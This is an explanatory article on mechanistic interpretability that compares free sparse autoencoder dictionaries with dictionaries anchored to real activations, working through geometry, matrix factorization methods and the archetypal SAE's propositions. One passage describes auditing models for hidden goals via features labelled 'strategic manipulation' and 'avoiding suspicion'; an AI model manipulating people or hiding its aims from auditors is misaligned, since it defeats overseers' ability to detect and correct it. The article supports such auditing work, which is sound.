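# Should interpretability dictionaries be constrained to lie near real activation data?

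## Feature dictionaries and what it means to tie them to data

A feature dictionary is a set of vectors that researchers use to break a neural network's internal activity into parts that a person may be able to name. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Most such dictionaries come from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn the vectors from samples of the activity and can point them in any direction. In 2025 and 2026 some researchers proposed building every vector only from activity that the network has actually produced, usually by averaging it. They hope the resulting vectors will be ones that the network uses, that a second training run would find again, and that people can understand. The objection is that real activity may be the wrong material to build the vectors from.

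### From neurons to feature directions

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. At each layer, it produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token of a text (a word or piece of a word) or every patch of an image. In Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, an activation has 2,304 entries. We can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions, or as the arrow from the origin to that point.

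The simplest way to read an activation would be one entry, or neuron, at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes a hypothetical neuron whose value is large at the word "blue" and close to zero everywhere else, and increasing that value shifts the model's output towards blue things. Such a neuron would be easy to interpret, but many neurons respond strongly to several concepts with no visible connection, which researchers call polysemanticity.

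The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network may represent far more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. This is possible because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles. Each neuron then takes part in many of these directions. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each concept its own.

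If concepts are directions, an activation should be a weighted sum of them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, illustrate this with the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". A good representation of it should reveal that the text is about tennis, that it mentions each of the two players, that the match was a final in England and that somebody won easily. The activation would then be the tennis direction plus the Djokovic direction plus a few others, each with its own weight, while the directions for cats and algebraic geometry would get a weight of zero. The sum is sparse, meaning that few of the available directions have non-zero weights. When there are more directions than dimensions, the same activation can be written as a weighted sum in infinitely many ways, and requiring sparsity can single one out.

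Peng and colleagues also tested the idea on two large models that turn a text into a single vector. They reasoned that if there is a fixed set of true features, a small dictionary should capture the most common ones and every larger dictionary should keep them. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had matches in all the larger dictionaries, which went up to 131,072 features. This is decent evidence for a shared set of directions, but not for the stronger claim that every concept is a direction. Barez and colleagues list representations that don't fit the linear picture, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces, and treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

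### How a sparse autoencoder learns its atoms

Nobody has the list of directions in advance, so researchers have to learn it from activations. The formula is short:

x ≈ zD

A dictionary D approximates an activation x as a weighted sum of feature vectors, x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ. Each feature vector dᵢ, called an atom, is a row of D, and the weights for x make up its code z. The number of atoms m is usually several times the number of entries in x.

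A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix of learned weights, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero, which gives the code. The decoder adds up the atoms, each weighted by its value in the code. Training adjusts the encoder and the atoms to shrink the squared difference between this sum and the original activation.

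Without a further constraint, the SAE could use a little of every atom for every activation, and no atom would mean anything in particular. Early SAEs therefore penalized the total size of the weights, but this penalty also makes weights too small even where a feature is plainly present. A TopK SAE avoids this by keeping only the k largest weights and setting the rest to zero. Reported values of k commonly range from 32 to 150.

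People work out what an atom means only after the dictionary is trained, from the inputs on which the atom gets its largest weights. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million atoms on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 atoms were active for a given token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One atom responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also to pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

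Only the reconstruction error keeps the atoms close to the data. An ordinary SAE is a free dictionary in this sense, because its atoms usually start at random and training moves them in whatever direction reduces that error.

### From free directions to observed activations

The geometry of tying atoms to data can be illustrated with three activations that have two entries each, plotted as the points P at (1, 3), Q at (3, 1) and R at (3, 3). The origin lies below and to the left of all three.

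A convex combination is a weighted average whose weights are never negative and sum to one. For example, half of P plus half of Q gives (2, 2), midway between them. The convex combinations of P, Q and R fill the triangle PQR, which is the convex hull of the three points. If the weights can have any sum but still can't be negative, points outside the triangle can be reached too, such as P plus Q, which is (4, 4). These combinations fill an infinite wedge with its tip at the origin and its edges running through P and Q. This wedge is the conic hull, and R doesn't extend it because R already lies inside. If negative weights are also allowed, the combinations include points outside the wedge, such as 1.25 times P minus 0.75 times Q, which is (−1, 3). Together they cover the whole sheet, which is the span of the points, so only an arrow that rises off the paper lies outside it.

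These regions give a scale of constraints on an atom, from loosest to tightest.

| What an atom may be | Rule | Example from the drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Any direction | None | An arrow rising off the sheet |
| A vector in the span of the data | Weighted sum of activations, weights of either sign | (−1, 3) |
| A point in the conic hull | Weighted sum, no negative weights | (4, 4) |
| A point in the convex hull | No negative weights, and they sum to one | (2.5, 2.5) |
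| A cluster average | Plain average of a group of neighbouring activations | (3, 2), from Q and R |
| A single observed activation | No averaging | (1, 3), which is P |

The best-known proposal, *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), keeps every dictionary atom in the convex hull of the data or, in a relaxed version, allows atoms to lie slightly outside it. Because the code has no negative weights, every reconstruction from the strict version lies in the conic hull of the data.

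The conic and convex rules permit exactly the same directions, because every point of the wedge in the drawing, except its tip, is a point of the triangle scaled up or down. The rules differ only in the lengths they allow, and the code rescales atoms anyway.

An atom that is an average of activations can lie inside the convex hull of the data and still be some distance from any activation. The midpoint of P and Q, for example, is (2, 2), where there is no activation. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) builds its dictionary from single activations instead. It goes through a stream of activations and keeps as a new exemplar any activation that is too far from the exemplars already kept. Each exemplar is therefore something the model produced on a prompt that one can look up.

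### What anchoring promises

In *Archetypal SAEs*, a plain-language account of their method, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) object to "floating" directions in free dictionaries and recommend "anchoring interpretations directly in real data". This recommendation combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false, so it is better to treat each as a separate question.

A feature is faithful if the model uses it. Fel and colleagues argue that probing an atom whose direction is unrelated to the data may not engage any meaningful mechanism inside the model. This is a reason to distrust atoms far from the data, but it doesn't show that atoms near the data are more faithful. Testing that requires intervening on the model. Barez and colleagues suggest removing the feature to see whether the concept disappears from the model's responses, activating it alone to see whether the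 matching behaviour appears, and checking that the effect is confined to the concept. Good reconstruction can't replace these tests. Templeton and colleagues steered the model's behaviour with their features, but still wrote that they lacked rigorous methods for judging whether those features capture the model's computations.

A dictionary is stable if retraining it finds the same features again. Free dictionaries have a reputation for being unstable, because two runs that differ only in their random seed can end with rather different atoms. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) explain in *Ablating Archetypes* that stability matters because an atom that reappears across runs is more likely to reflect real structure in the model than an accident of one run. They add that this inference works only if the runs started from different places and converged, since two runs that began with identical atoms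 and barely moved would agree whether or not those atoms reflected real structure.

A feature is interpretable if a person can tell what it means. An anchored atom is easier to start interpreting, at least when it comes from one activation or a handful, because one can read the inputs behind it. For atoms in general, researchers write a description and check it against the inputs that activate the atom. Templeton and colleagues had a language model score such matches from 0, for irrelevant, to 3, for a feature that cleanly identifies the text. A high score does not show that a feature is faithful, and a low score may not show that it is unfaithful, because networks may rely on concepts for which people have no words.

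Auditors can use these dictionaries to look for goals or habits that a model's answers don't reveal. An auditor runs the model on a set of prompts, lists the atoms with the largest weights along with their descriptions, and intervenes on any suspicious features to see whether they have an effect. *AuditBench* (2026) automates the listing by giving an AI agent the features active in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 50 prompts, after filtering out those that concern only syntax. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) gives auditors descriptions, example activations and intervention results side by side. Companies also audit their own models this way. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's work on its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

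An auditor who finds "avoiding suspicion" near the top of the list would want to know whether the label is right, whether the model acts on the feature, and whether a colleague who trained a new dictionary would find it too. Even if all three are true, the auditor could still draw the wrong conclusion. Templeton and colleagues warn that a model can represent lying without being deceptive itself.

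### Why real activations may be the wrong material

Building features from activations is a problem because, if the sparse-sum hypothesis is right, an activation is almost always a mixture of several features. If the horizontal axis on the earlier sheet of paper stands for "tree" and the vertical axis for "sidewalk", then P is mostly sidewalk, Q is mostly tree, and R is half and half. The pure tree direction runs along the horizontal axis, outside the wedge, so no average of P, Q and R points that way. A free atom can lie on the axis, but the closest an anchored atom can get is Q, about 18 degrees away.

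One activation with a tree and no sidewalk would widen the wedge to include the axis, which would solve the problem. So much depends on how often features occur alone. Free dictionaries also fail on features that always occur together, as Peng and colleagues point out. The disputed cases are features that sometimes occur without one another but always occur with at least one other feature.

Rumbelow, who favours anchoring, gives an example of this kind as a limitation of the exemplar method. Suppose the activation at a colour word contains a heavy colour feature, a lighter one for the language of the sentence and a still lighter one for grammatical role. A coarse dictionary will have one region per colour, with French and English words together. A finer one splits each colour by language, and a still finer one also splits by grammatical role, but no region represents French alone. In a small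 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, with prompts that named one colour in brackets and another at the end, the coarse dictionary sorted prompts by the final colour and finer ones sorted them by colour pair, but none had a region for the bracketed colour alone.

Averaging can partly isolate a feature such as redness. If we average the activations for red words across many languages and grammatical roles, redness remains while the other features blend into a common background. Subtracting the average of all activations removes most of that background. This works well only when the other features vary independently of redness.

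In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) express the worry mathematically by modeling a family of concepts, such as fruit with its members apple, banana and pear. Each member is the shared fruit direction plus its own remainder. They argue that an atom averaged from samples can't be a pure apple, because it picks up some of the remainders of banana and pear. They call the argument a heuristic and add an assumption that this contamination occurs. The argument depends mostly on that assumption, because in their model each fruit switches on independently of the others. Occasionally a sample therefore contains only an apple, and that sample is the pure apple vector.

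## How the constrained and unconstrained methods choose their features

Most dictionary methods, old and new, solve the same problem. Stack the activations as the rows of a matrix A, their codes as the rows of Z and the atoms as the rows of D. Each method then looks for the Z and D that minimize

||A − ZD||²

which is the squared reconstruction error added up over all the activations. The methods differ in what they require of the codes and the atoms. Fel and colleagues use this frame to compare SAEs with older techniques, and the table extends their comparison.

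| Method | Rule for the codes Z | Rule for the atoms D |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | A single weight of 1, the rest 0 | None, but they end up as cluster averages |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | None | At right angles to each other |
| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | No negative weights | No negative entries |
| Semi-NMF | No negative weights | None |
| Convex NMF | No negative weights | Convex combinations of activations |
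| Archetypal analysis | No negative weights, and they sum to one | Convex combinations of activations |
| TopK SAE | No negative weights, at most k above zero | None |
| Archetypal SAE on a TopK encoder | No negative weights, at most k above zero | Convex combinations of reference points |

A TopK SAE is therefore semi-NMF with a limit on the number of active atoms and an encoder that computes each code in one pass. An archetypal SAE is convex NMF with the same two additions. The choice between free and anchored atoms is much older than SAEs. *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) introduced both options.

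### From cluster averages to free atoms

Four points in the plane illustrate the rules, P = (1, 3), S = (6, 2), T = (6, 4) and U = (9, 3). U lies in the same direction from the origin as S but one and a half times as far out, so if directions represent features, S and U are the same feature at two strengths. Each method's dictionary has two atoms.

The k-means algorithm alternates between assigning every point to its nearest atom and moving every atom to the average of its points. On this data it leaves P on its own and groups the other three around (7, 3), with a total squared error of 8. As a dictionary this is crude. A code can only name the nearest atom, so S, T and U all get the same reconstruction. The atoms are easy to trace, though, since each is a plain average of activations. (Rumbelow's Exemplar Partitioning is a close relative.)

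Ding and colleagues get from k-means to semi-NMF by letting the codes take any non-negative values, which can only improve the fit. Their algorithm starts from a k-means solution and then alternates too. With the atoms fixed, it multiplies every weight in the codes by a positive factor that lowers the error, so no weight ever becomes negative. With the codes fixed, the best atoms follow from ordinary least squares:

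D = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀA

According to this formula, even the best free atoms are weighted sums of activations, like cluster averages. They are free because the inverse of ZᵀZ usually has negative entries, so the sum can subtract some activations from others.

Allowing subtraction makes a large difference on the four points. The points fill a wedge that runs from the direction of P to the shared direction of S and U. Any two atoms whose wedge contains this one can reproduce all four points exactly. The axes (0, 1) and (1, 0) are one such pair, and each lies 18 degrees outside the data. The horizontal atom (1, 0) is three sixteenths of S minus one eighth of P, and no average of the four points has that direction. The error is zero for the axes, for P and S, and for infinitely many other pairs, including some with wedges between those two in width and some with wedges wider than the axes', so the error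 cannot be used to choose among them. That choice requires a further assumption, and the theorems about when a dictionary is unique concern such assumptions.

Ordinary NMF narrows the choice a little by forbidding negative entries in the atoms, so they can't lie beyond the axes but can still lie on them. In *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis*, Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues (2025) also point out that NMF atoms can span a wider cone than the data need, and that they become harder to interpret as they move away from the data. NMF also requires nonnegative data, and activations often have negative entries, so Fel and colleagues compare SAEs with semi-NMF and convex NMF instead.

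An SAE has no formula for its best atoms and reaches them by many small steps. Each step moves atom dⱼ in the direction

Σᵢ zᵢⱼ (aᵢ − âᵢ)

where aᵢ is an activation, âᵢ is its current reconstruction and zᵢⱼ is the weight of the atom in its code. In words, the atom moves towards whatever the reconstruction still misses on the activations that use it. Fel and colleagues split this sum into two parts. One part, ZᵀA, pulls the atoms towards the data. The other, −ZᵀZD, depends on where the atoms already are, and hence on the random start. They suggest that this other part may dominate in high dimensions, which could explain both why free atoms drift away from the data and why two runs end in different places. They offer this as a possible explanation and don't prove it.

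The subtraction also lets an unconstrained dictionary learn the pure tree direction from activations that mix tree and sidewalk, because once one atom accounts for the sidewalk, only the tree is left to reconstruct. The same step lets atoms drift away from the data, so a constraint against drift will also restrict the dictionary's ability to isolate features.

### Archetypal analysis

The idea of building atoms by averaging came from a problem in modeling air pollution. In *Archetypal Analysis*, Cutler and Breiman (1994) describe computer models of ozone in the lower atmosphere that took about 24 hours to simulate a single day. A project could simulate only a few days, so somebody had to pick days that represented the rest.

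Their simplest illustration uses six head measurements from each of 200 Swiss soldiers, which the army had collected to design face masks. PCA summarizes such data with a few patterns, but the first four patterns did not correspond to any real or imaginable head. In some of them, the distance between two points on the head was negative. Three decades later, Fel and colleagues made much the same complaint about SAE atoms that lie away from real activation data.

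Cutler and Breiman avoid impossible heads by using convex combinations twice. Each archetype is a weighted average of data points, and each data point is approximately a weighted average of archetypes:

dⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ aᵢ and aᵢ ≈ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ dⱼ

The weights in both sums are non-negative and add up to one. In matrix form, D = WA, and the task is to choose the W and Z that minimize ||A − ZWA||².

No formula gives both sets of weights at once, but each is a standard least-squares problem when the other is fixed. The algorithm therefore alternates:

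1. Pick a few data points at random as the first archetypes.
2. Keep the archetypes fixed. For each data point, find the nearest point in the convex hull of the archetypes. The weights that produce this nearest point are the code.
3. Keep the codes fixed and go through the archetypes one at a time. For each, work out what the other archetypes leave unexplained, and choose the weighted average of data points that accounts for it best.
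4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error hardly falls any more.

Suppose the algorithm starts with archetypes at P and S. The convex hull of two archetypes is the line segment between them, so step 2 matches each point to the nearest point on that segment. This reproduces P and S exactly but misses T and especially U, for a total error of 13.8. Step 3 leaves the archetype at P and moves the other from S to (7.18, 2.97). With new codes, the error is 5.3. Another round moves the second archetype to (7.97, 3.00) and reduces the error to 3.1. That archetype keeps moving right until it reaches U, where the error is 2. No straight line has a smaller total squared distance from the four points than the horizontal line through P and U, so no two archetypes could give a smaller error.

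Both archetypes end up on the edge of the data because moving an interior archetype outward, directly away from the other, never worsens the fit. Suppose the archetypes were P and the interior point (7, 3), with an error of 6. Moving the interior one directly away from P takes it to the edge of the hull at U. The new segment contains the old one, so every earlier reconstruction is still available. No point gets a worse fit, and U gets a better one. Cutler and Breiman prove that for any number of archetypes from two up to the number of data points on the boundary, some best solution has all of its archetypes on the boundary. A single archetype is an exception, because the best one is the mean.

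The proof depends on the rule that codes sum to one. *A geometric approach to archetypal analysis and non-negative matrix factorization* (2014) explains that archetypes lie on the data's convex hull because the data points have to be convex combinations of them. Under that rule, a reconstruction can never lie further out than the archetypes, so the archetypes have to be far out themselves. Alcacer and colleagues describe archetypal analysis and clustering as complementary because archetypal analysis finds extreme examples and clustering finds typical ones.

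Cutler and Breiman acknowledge that looking for the edge of the data makes the method sensitive to outliers. They also found that the alternating algorithm often stops at a solution that isn't the best. In 500 random starts on the soldiers' head data, this never happened with two archetypes, but it happened in 27% of the runs with three, 51% with four and 73% with five. They dealt with this by restarting many times and keeping the best result. A dictionary for a neural network has thousands of atoms, so a convex-hull constraint alone may not lead every run to the same dictionary.

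### Convex NMF, or half of archetypal analysis

Convex NMF, like archetypal analysis, requires atoms to be weighted averages of data points, but it doesn't require codes to sum to one. The literature doesn't always separate the two methods. *Near-Convex Archetypal Analysis* (De Handschutter, Gillis and colleagues, 2019) uses "convex NMF" as another name for archetypal analysis. The difference matters a good deal for neural networks because an archetypal SAE, despite its name, follows convex NMF and doesn't require codes to sum to one.

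In the example, archetypal analysis gives S and T the same code. The point (6, 3) is the nearest to both on the segment from P to U, so each gets a weight of 0.375 on P and 0.625 on U. S is a weaker version of U, but because the weights must sum to one, the code can't represent S as a smaller amount of U alone and assigns the remaining weight to P.

Convex NMF avoids this problem. Let its atoms be P and (7.5, 2.5), the midpoint between S and U. Then S is 0.8 times the second atom, U is 1.2 times it, and T is 0.75 times P plus 0.7 times the second atom, so the total error is zero. SAEs need this freedom to scale atoms because they are supposed to record whether a feature is present and how strongly.

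S, U or any point between them would work as well as the midpoint here, because the code can make up for any difference in length. Since an atom's length doesn't matter, moving it further from the origin gains nothing, and it need not be an extreme point of the data. Its direction still matters because, if a code may use all the atoms at once, a wider wedge covers more data, so atoms tend towards the edges of the wedge.

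Atoms are pulled towards the edge of the wedge because they can combine, so a sparse code weakens this tendency. Suppose each of the four points may use only one atom, as in a TopK SAE with k = 1, and atoms may point in any direction. The best pair is then P and the direction of (7, 2.93), with an error of 2.61. This is almost exactly the direction of (7, 3), the k-means average of S, T and U. The point (7, 2.93) lies inside the convex hull, so an anchored dictionary could contain the same atom without increasing the error.

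| Method | Atoms | Total squared error | Code for T |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | (1, 3) and (7, 3) | 8 | 0 and 1 |
| Archetypal analysis | (1, 3) and (9, 3) | 2 | 0.375 and 0.625 |
| Convex NMF | (1, 3) and (7.5, 2.5), among others | 0 | 0.75 and 0.7 |
| Semi-NMF | (0, 1) and (1, 0), among many others | 0 | 4 and 6 |
| Free atoms, one per point | (1, 3) and (7, 2.93) | 2.61 | 0 and 0.93 |

Ding and colleagues use a slightly larger example, with seven data vectors of five entries each and two atoms. After scaling all atoms to length one, they measure how far each method's atoms lie from the k-means averages. The distance is 0.08 for convex NMF and 0.53 for semi-NMF. The constraint therefore gives atoms that resemble cluster averages, with a modest increase in reconstruction error of about 10%, from 0.279 for semi-NMF to 0.309 for convex NMF.

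It also made the codes sparser without any penalty or limit. On seven real datasets, 49% to 64% of the weights in the convex NMF codes were above a small threshold, compared with 82% to nearly 100% for semi-NMF. The weights that build the atoms tend to be sparse as well. *Efficient and Generalizable Archetypal Analysis for Discrete Data* (Wedenborg, Hinrich and Mørup, 2026) reports that in archetypal analysis, too, each archetype is usually made up of relatively few observations.

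Dropping the sum-to-one rule also makes the results depend on where the origin is. In archetypal analysis the origin makes no difference, and Alcacer and colleagues cite a proof that the weights stay the same if one subtracts the average from every data point. Convex NMF, semi-NMF and SAEs all build wedges whose tip is at the origin, so centring the data changes what they can express. If we subtract the average, (5.5, 3), from the four points, they surround the origin and no wedge with two edges can hold them all, so two atoms no longer give the perfect fit they gave before centring.

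### The archetypal SAE, step by step

Fel and colleagues leave the encoder of the SAE alone and change only how it stores its atoms. In an ordinary SAE, the entries of D are themselves the numbers that training adjusts. In an archetypal SAE, training adjusts a matrix W of averaging weights, and the dictionary is

D = WA

Each row of W lists how much of each activation goes into one atom. The entries in each row are nonnegative and sum to one, which makes W row-stochastic. Any SAE can use a dictionary built this way. In most of their experiments, Fel and colleagues combine it with a TopK encoder to keep the codes sparse.

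In this form, the method needs far too many averaging weights to be practical. The main test case is DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, which produces over 250 million activations from the 1.28 million images in the ImageNet collection. A dictionary of 3,840 atoms, five times the 768 entries in each activation, would need nearly a trillion averaging weights.

The solution is to average over a much smaller matrix C of reference points, so that D = WC. If C contained every corner of the data's convex hull, W could still produce all the same atoms, because every point in the hull is a weighted average of its corners. But finding the corners of 250 million points in 768 dimensions is also infeasible.

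Fel and colleagues therefore tried five ways of choosing C, using DINOv2 and a strict archetypal SAE. Three were outlier detectors: local outlier factor, which compares each point with its neighbours; isolation forests, which flag points that a few random splits can separate from the rest; and one-class support vector machines, which draw a boundary around the dense regions. The fourth reduced the activations to their ten main principal components and took the corners of the hull in that space. The fifth, k-means, worked best. With 32,000 cluster averages, it gave a reconstruction error comparable to that of a free SAE.

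This result seems strange because, in theory, the atoms should be at the corners of the hull, whereas k-means produces averages, which lie inside it. The one-atom-per-point fit suggests that, with sparse codes, the most useful directions may run through the middle of groups of activations, and cluster averages are good at finding those directions. An outlier detector lets the atoms span a larger region, but much of that region may contain few activations.

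With 32,000 reference points, W has about 123 million entries. This is manageable, but a free dictionary of the same size has only 2.9 million numbers to learn. An anchored dictionary therefore has more parameters, even though it is more restricted.

C stays fixed during training. W starts as the identity matrix, so each atom starts as the corresponding cluster average. Before its first step, an archetypal SAE is therefore a k-means dictionary with a different encoder. Two runs with the same C also start from the same atoms, which matters when interpreting how much they agree.

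The entries in each row of W are the weights of an average, so they must be nonnegative and sum to 1. A training step changes them to reduce the reconstruction error, which can break these rules. The program repairs each row by setting negative entries to zero (the ReLU function) and dividing the remaining entries by their sum. If a step turns a row into 0.7, 0.5 and −0.2, the repair gives 0.58, 0.42 and 0. A weight at zero can become positive in a later step, so an atom can use reference points that it didn't use at the start. *Archetypal analysis for machine learning and data mining* had already introduced an algorithm of this general kind, called projected gradient, to run archetypal analysis on large datasets.

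The strict method, A-SAE, has no further steps. Its atoms lie in the convex hull of the cluster averages, which is smaller than the convex hull of the data. In the four-point example, let the reference points be the two k-means averages, P and (7, 3). The atoms can then point only in directions between those of P and (7, 3). S and U lie just outside this wedge, so the smallest possible error rises from 0 to 0.9.

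### What delta trades off

The relaxed version, RA-SAE, makes up for the lost room by adding a learned correction to every atom:

D = WC + Λ

Λ has the same shape as the dictionary and starts at zero. The formula in the paper bounds its squared size by a constant, delta (δ), but the code that Fel and colleagues published instead shrinks any row of Λ longer than delta to length delta. So in practice, delta is the greatest distance an atom can lie from the hull of the reference points.

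In the example, a delta of 0.64 lets the atom at (7, 3) move to the direction of S and U, which brings the error back to zero. The atom would need a delta of 3 to reach the horizontal axis, which no average of the four points can reach. A small delta can therefore restore directions that k-means removes from the hull while still keeping atoms away from most directions that the data don't contain. The method is the strict A-SAE when delta is zero, and it approaches a free dictionary initialized at cluster averages as delta grows.

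Delta limits the length of the correction, but an atom's meaning depends on its direction. A correction of length 1 can turn an atom of length 28 by only about two degrees. The same correction can turn an atom of length 2 by 30 degrees, and an atom shorter than the correction can end up pointing in any direction. Fel and colleagues standardize every entry of the activations to mean 0 and variance 1, so activations with 768 entries typically have a length of about 28. Averaging different activations gives a shorter atom. For example, an even average of 100 such activations at right angles to each other would have a length of 2.8, and a correction of length 1 could turn it by 21 degrees. The same delta therefore lets an atom that blends many different activations turn much further than one built from a few similar ones. Someone who wants every atom to stay equally close to the data would do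 better to limit the angle.

Others had relaxed archetypal analysis before. Javadi and Montanari (2017), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization via Archetypal Analysis*, consider the hull constraint too strict for many applications, since a collection of mixtures may contain no pure sample. They replace the constraint with a penalty and minimize the sum of two distances:

(distance of the data from the hull of the archetypes) + λ × (distance of the archetypes from the hull of the data)

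When λ is infinite, no archetype can leave the hull, and the method is the same as Cutler and Breiman's. When λ is zero, no penalty keeps the archetypes near the data, and requiring their entries to be non-negative gives a form of NMF. For values in between, an archetype can move any distance outside the hull as long as the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty. RA-SAE instead allows movement up to delta outside the hull without penalty, and none beyond that. De Handschutter and colleagues also relax the constraint, because archetypal analysis usually fits the data poorly. Their atoms are still linear combinations of data points, but not necessarily convex ones.

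The slack in RA-SAE's constraint improves reconstruction. On DINOv2, with dictionaries of 2,000 atoms, an unconstrained TopK SAE captured 89.5% of the variance in the activations and RA-SAE captured 89.3%. Convex NMF, whose atoms obey nearly the same rule as RA-SAE's, captured only 55.5%. The constraint does not explain this gap, because semi-NMF, which places no constraint on its atoms, captured only 67.4%. How a method computes and trains its codes evidently matters more for reconstruction than whether its atoms are constrained.

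Relaxing the constraint weakens the guarantee that atoms resemble data, and the right amount of slack seems to depend on the size of the dictionary. For several image classifiers, Fel and colleagues compared the atoms with the directions that the final layer uses to tell classes apart. They averaged the similarity of the best-matching atom for each class, so a score of 1 would mean a perfect match for every class. On the classifier ConvNeXt, with 512 atoms, a strict dictionary scored 0.22 and a relaxed one (delta = 1) scored 0.12, compared with 0.17 for a free SAE. With about 32,000 atoms, the strict dictionary scored 0.40 and the relaxed one 0.56, while the free SAE stayed at 0.17. The strict and relaxed dictionaries also switched order on a second model, ViT, but on ResNet the relaxed dictionary scored higher at every size.

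## What the geometry proves about features built from data

Experiments can show how archetypal dictionaries behave on particular models, but only a proof can show that they must behave that way. In an appendix, Fel and colleagues give four propositions (E.1 to E.4) about dictionaries of the form D = WA, where each row of W holds the weights of an average. All four are mathematically correct. The first describes the constraint accurately, but the other three guarantee much less than one would hope.

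### Four propositions

By Proposition E.1, every atom lies in the convex hull of the activations, and every reconstruction lies in their conic hull. The first claim holds because each atom is constructed as a weighted average of activations. For the second, a reconstruction is ZD = Z(WA) = (ZW)A. Z and W have no negative entries, so ZW has none either, and the reconstruction is a sum of activations with non-negative weights. Both claims also hold when the atoms are averages of k-means centres, since the centres are themselves averages of activations. They don't hold for the relaxed version, RA-SAE, because its correction can move an atom outside both hulls.

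Proposition E.2 is about stability. Let D and D′ be two archetypal dictionaries with m atoms each, built from datasets A and A′ that differ by at most ε. Writing ||·|| for the square root of the sum of all squared entries, the proposition is

||D − D′|| ≤ √m ε + 2√m · min(||A||, ||A′||)

For two training runs on the same activations, ε is zero and the proposition's bound is 2√m · ||A||, which is loose. Two atoms of length one differ by at most 2, when they point in opposite directions, so any two dictionaries of such atoms differ by at most 2√m, however they are built. If the activations also have length one, ||A|| is the square root of their number. With 32,000 reference points, the bound is therefore 179 times the largest possible gap between two such dictionaries.

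Fel and colleagues fix the length of free atoms at one in an appendix, which gives free dictionaries a simpler and tighter bound of 2√m. Yet they write in the same appendix that free dictionaries have no comparably simple bound.

The bound is this loose because W and W′ can be any averaging weights, and the proof does not involve training. One run could put all its atoms on one activation and the next run could put them all on another, and both would satisfy the constraint. If the averaging weights stay fixed while the data shift a little, the atoms shift only a little, and the term √m ε bounds that shift. E.2 does not address whether two runs choose the same weights.

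Proposition E.3 states that the rank of an archetypal dictionary, meaning the number of independent directions its vectors cover, can't exceed the rank of the data. Fel and colleagues suggest that this favours simpler, more structured dictionaries. But DINOv2's activations have 768 entries, so no dictionary for them can have a rank above 768. If hundreds of millions of activations cover all 768 dimensions, the proposition adds no further limit.

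The paper also reports a softer quantity, the stable rank, which is the total squared length of the atoms divided by the part that lies along the strongest direction. On DINOv2 it was 5.9 for RA-SAE, 142 for an ordinary TopK SAE, and 5.4 for semi-NMF, which puts no constraint on its atoms. A hull constraint therefore isn't necessary for a low stable rank, although the gap between RA-SAE and TopK is consistent with the constraint lowering it.

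Proposition E.4 comes closest to proving the main promise of anchoring, that atoms resemble real activations. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. An atom's out-of-distribution (OOD) score is one minus its cosine similarity with the nearest activation, so a lower score means a closer match. Each atom is a weighted average of activations, which the proposition assumes have length one and are at right angles to each other. The atom's score is then at most one minus the largest weight in its average.

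If one activation has 90% of the weight, the score is at most 0.1, which is a useful guarantee. If the weight is spread evenly, the guarantee nearly vanishes. Suppose an atom is the equal average of q such activations. Its product with each of them is 1/q and its own length is 1/√q, so its cosine with each is

(1/q) / (1/√q) = 1/√q

For 4 activations this is 0.5, and for 100 it is 0.1, which is almost a right angle. An atom of this kind is in the middle of the hull but not close to any activation, unless some other activation happens to lie nearby.

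The more similar a set of activations are to one another, the closer their average is in direction to each of them. If q activations have equal norm and every pair has cosine c, the cosine between their average and each of them is √((1 + (q − 1)c)/q).

| Cosine between the averaged activations | Average of 4 | Average of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

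The average of a tight cluster is close to the cluster's members, regardless of how many there are. But the convex hull also contains averages of unrelated activations. In practice, an archetypal SAE averages k-means centres, so even when one weight dominates a row of W, the atom is only guaranteed to be near a centre. The distance from that centre to the nearest actual activation depends on the clustering.

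### The constraint forbids subtraction

The best free atoms are also weighted sums of activations, but some of the weights are usually negative. The least-squares formula behind this identifies exactly what anchoring takes away. With the codes Z fixed, the derivative of ||A − ZD||² with respect to D is zero at the minimum:

Zᵀ(A − ZD) = 0, so ZᵀZD = ZᵀA and D = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀA

as long as ZᵀZ has an inverse. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) gives this formula as one step of a standard algorithm, the method of optimal directions. In *Kernel Coding* (2014), a general result called the representer theorem likewise makes the atoms weighted sums of training samples, for data that have first gone through a nonlinear transformation.

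With two atoms, we can write out the inverse. Let u and v be the sums of the squared weights of atoms 1 and 2, and let c be the sum of the products of their weights, which measures how much they are active together. Then

d₁ = (v Σᵢ zᵢ₁aᵢ − c Σᵢ zᵢ₂aᵢ) / (uv − c²)

The first sum collects the activations that use atom 1. The second removes whatever the first includes only because atom 2 tends to be active at the same time.

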